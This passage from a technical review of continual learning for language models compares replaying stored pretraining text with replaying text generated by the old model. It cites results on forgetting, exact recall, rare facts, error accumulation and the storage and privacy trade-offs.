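$$\text{rise in loss} \approx g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

On the model's own pretraining text, g is close to zero because pretraining has already minimized that loss, but this isn't true of borrowed text. The model can lower its loss by learning the borrowed text, which can hide forgetting of something else. A score based on matching the old model's predictions would avoid this problem, because any departure from them would raise it. *Replay on Demand* proposes such a score but doesn't test it, since that would require storing or recomputing the old model's full distributions.

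Borrowed text does not necessarily protect worse than original text at the same replay share. With 17% replay on German, Nemotron lost 6.7 points while replaying its own data, and Qwen lost 5.2 while replaying Nemotron's. The models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it shows no sign that borrowed text is much worse.

### Mixing original and generated text in a released model

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a released model that combines original and generated replay. Jupiter-N adapts Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose training data NVIDIA has published, to Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Three of its nine training datasets are replay:

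- 15,000 conversations from NVIDIA's published instruction-following data (52.0 million tokens)
- 8,200 answers that the unmodified model wrote to chat and instruction prompts (13.3 million)
- 2,060 of the unmodified model's longer reasoning traces (3.3 million)

Together they make up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the listed tokens, because the terminal sessions are so long. Published text makes up three-quarters of the replayed tokens.

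Jupiter-N gained 9.1 points on a terminal benchmark and 5.25 on a 400-question Welsh test. It scored 94.0% on GSM8K, against 93.6% for the original model, and followed instructions at least as well. The recipe worked, but these results don't show that replay was responsible, because Drayson didn't train a 120-billion-parameter version without replay, and one pass of LoRA at a low learning rate might have caused little forgetting anyway.

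Trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model are more informative about generated text alone. With reasoning switched on, the base model scored 88.7% on instruction following and 85.8% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning without generated replay lowered these scores to 86.1% and 81.7%. With generated replay, instruction following recovered to 88.2%, but GSM8K was 81.1%. The generated replay came from chat and instruction prompts, which may be why it didn't help with mathematics. Drayson also changed other settings between these trials, so they aren't a controlled comparison. The remaining gap was one reason for adding published data to the final mixture.

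### What stored text still offers

The clearest advantage of stored text is that it can correct the old model's mistakes. By the equation for the two losses, the average next-token loss on text sampled from the old model is lowest when the new model's probabilities equal the old ones. Generated replay can therefore preserve the old model's knowledge of a domain, but it also preserves mistakes and does not train the new model to improve on that knowledge. If the old model has a wrong date for a battle, some of the generated text will contain that date, while real text can correct it. Training the new model to match the old model's predictions has the same limit on any text, so a developer who does this on stored originals gives up the advantage.

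Errors can accumulate over many stages because each stage's model generates the replay for the next. For example, a model that kept 99% of its older facts at each stage would have about 37% of the first stage's facts left after 99 more stages. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* lists drifting quality and hallucinated material among the risks of generated replay. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) analyzes how replacing real data with generated samples affects the statistical assumptions behind this kind of training.

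The nearest test of exact recall is in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which taught a model 100 small sets of questions and answers in turn, without keeping any of them, and then asked the same questions again. Ordinary fine-tuning retained 1.2% of the answers on average. No single method, including generated replay with the old model's predictions as targets, retained more than 8.1%. Combining generated replay with two other penalties and a separate LoRA update for each set retained 34.9%.

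Part of the difficulty was the small amount of replay. The model generated only 300 sequences before each new set. By the last set of the two larger datasets it had seen 9,900 earlier questions, so even 300 perfect, distinct sequences would have covered only 3% of them. The experiment did not test replay with stored questions, so the claim that stored text would better preserve exact wording is an inference. The inference is strong for laws, quotations and software documentation, where a paraphrase is an error.

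For rare facts, stored text helps mainly if the developer can choose what to keep. Suppose a fact appears in one pretraining sequence out of a million. A random store of 1,000 sequences has about a 0.1% chance of containing it, as would 1,000 sequences generated by a model that reproduced its training data perfectly. A developer who knows which facts matter can store the passages that contain them.

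Replaying only some of the facts doesn't fully protect the rest. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,000 random pairs of character strings until it got them all right, and then on a different set of facts. Accuracy on the pairs fell to 13.5%. Replaying 10% of them raised it to 41.6%. If the model got all 200 replayed pairs right, it must also have got about 35% of the other pairs right.

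Mixing in generic text sometimes preserved earlier facts better than replaying stored ones. When Chen and colleagues mixed random words into the first stage and public text into the second, accuracy on the random pairs reached 53.2%. With trivia questions, adding public text to the second stage alone raised accuracy from 39.8% to 90.6%, while adding random words there lowered it to 22.3%. The comparison with replay is uneven because they added two generic texts for every new example but replayed only 200 stored pairs. The advantage also depended on the content of the second stage. When it was code, mathematics or chat, replaying 10% of the stored facts raised accuracy from 40.1% to 83.9%, and adding public text lowered accuracy on the random pairs.

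Storage is a weak reason to prefer generated text. A frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, enough to store 4 billion tokens of text. Generated text is more useful when the developer isn't allowed to keep the original, but it may not satisfy a request for deletion. A model that has memorized someone's personal details can reproduce them in its replay text, and training on that text would reinforce them. None of these experiments measured how often this happens.
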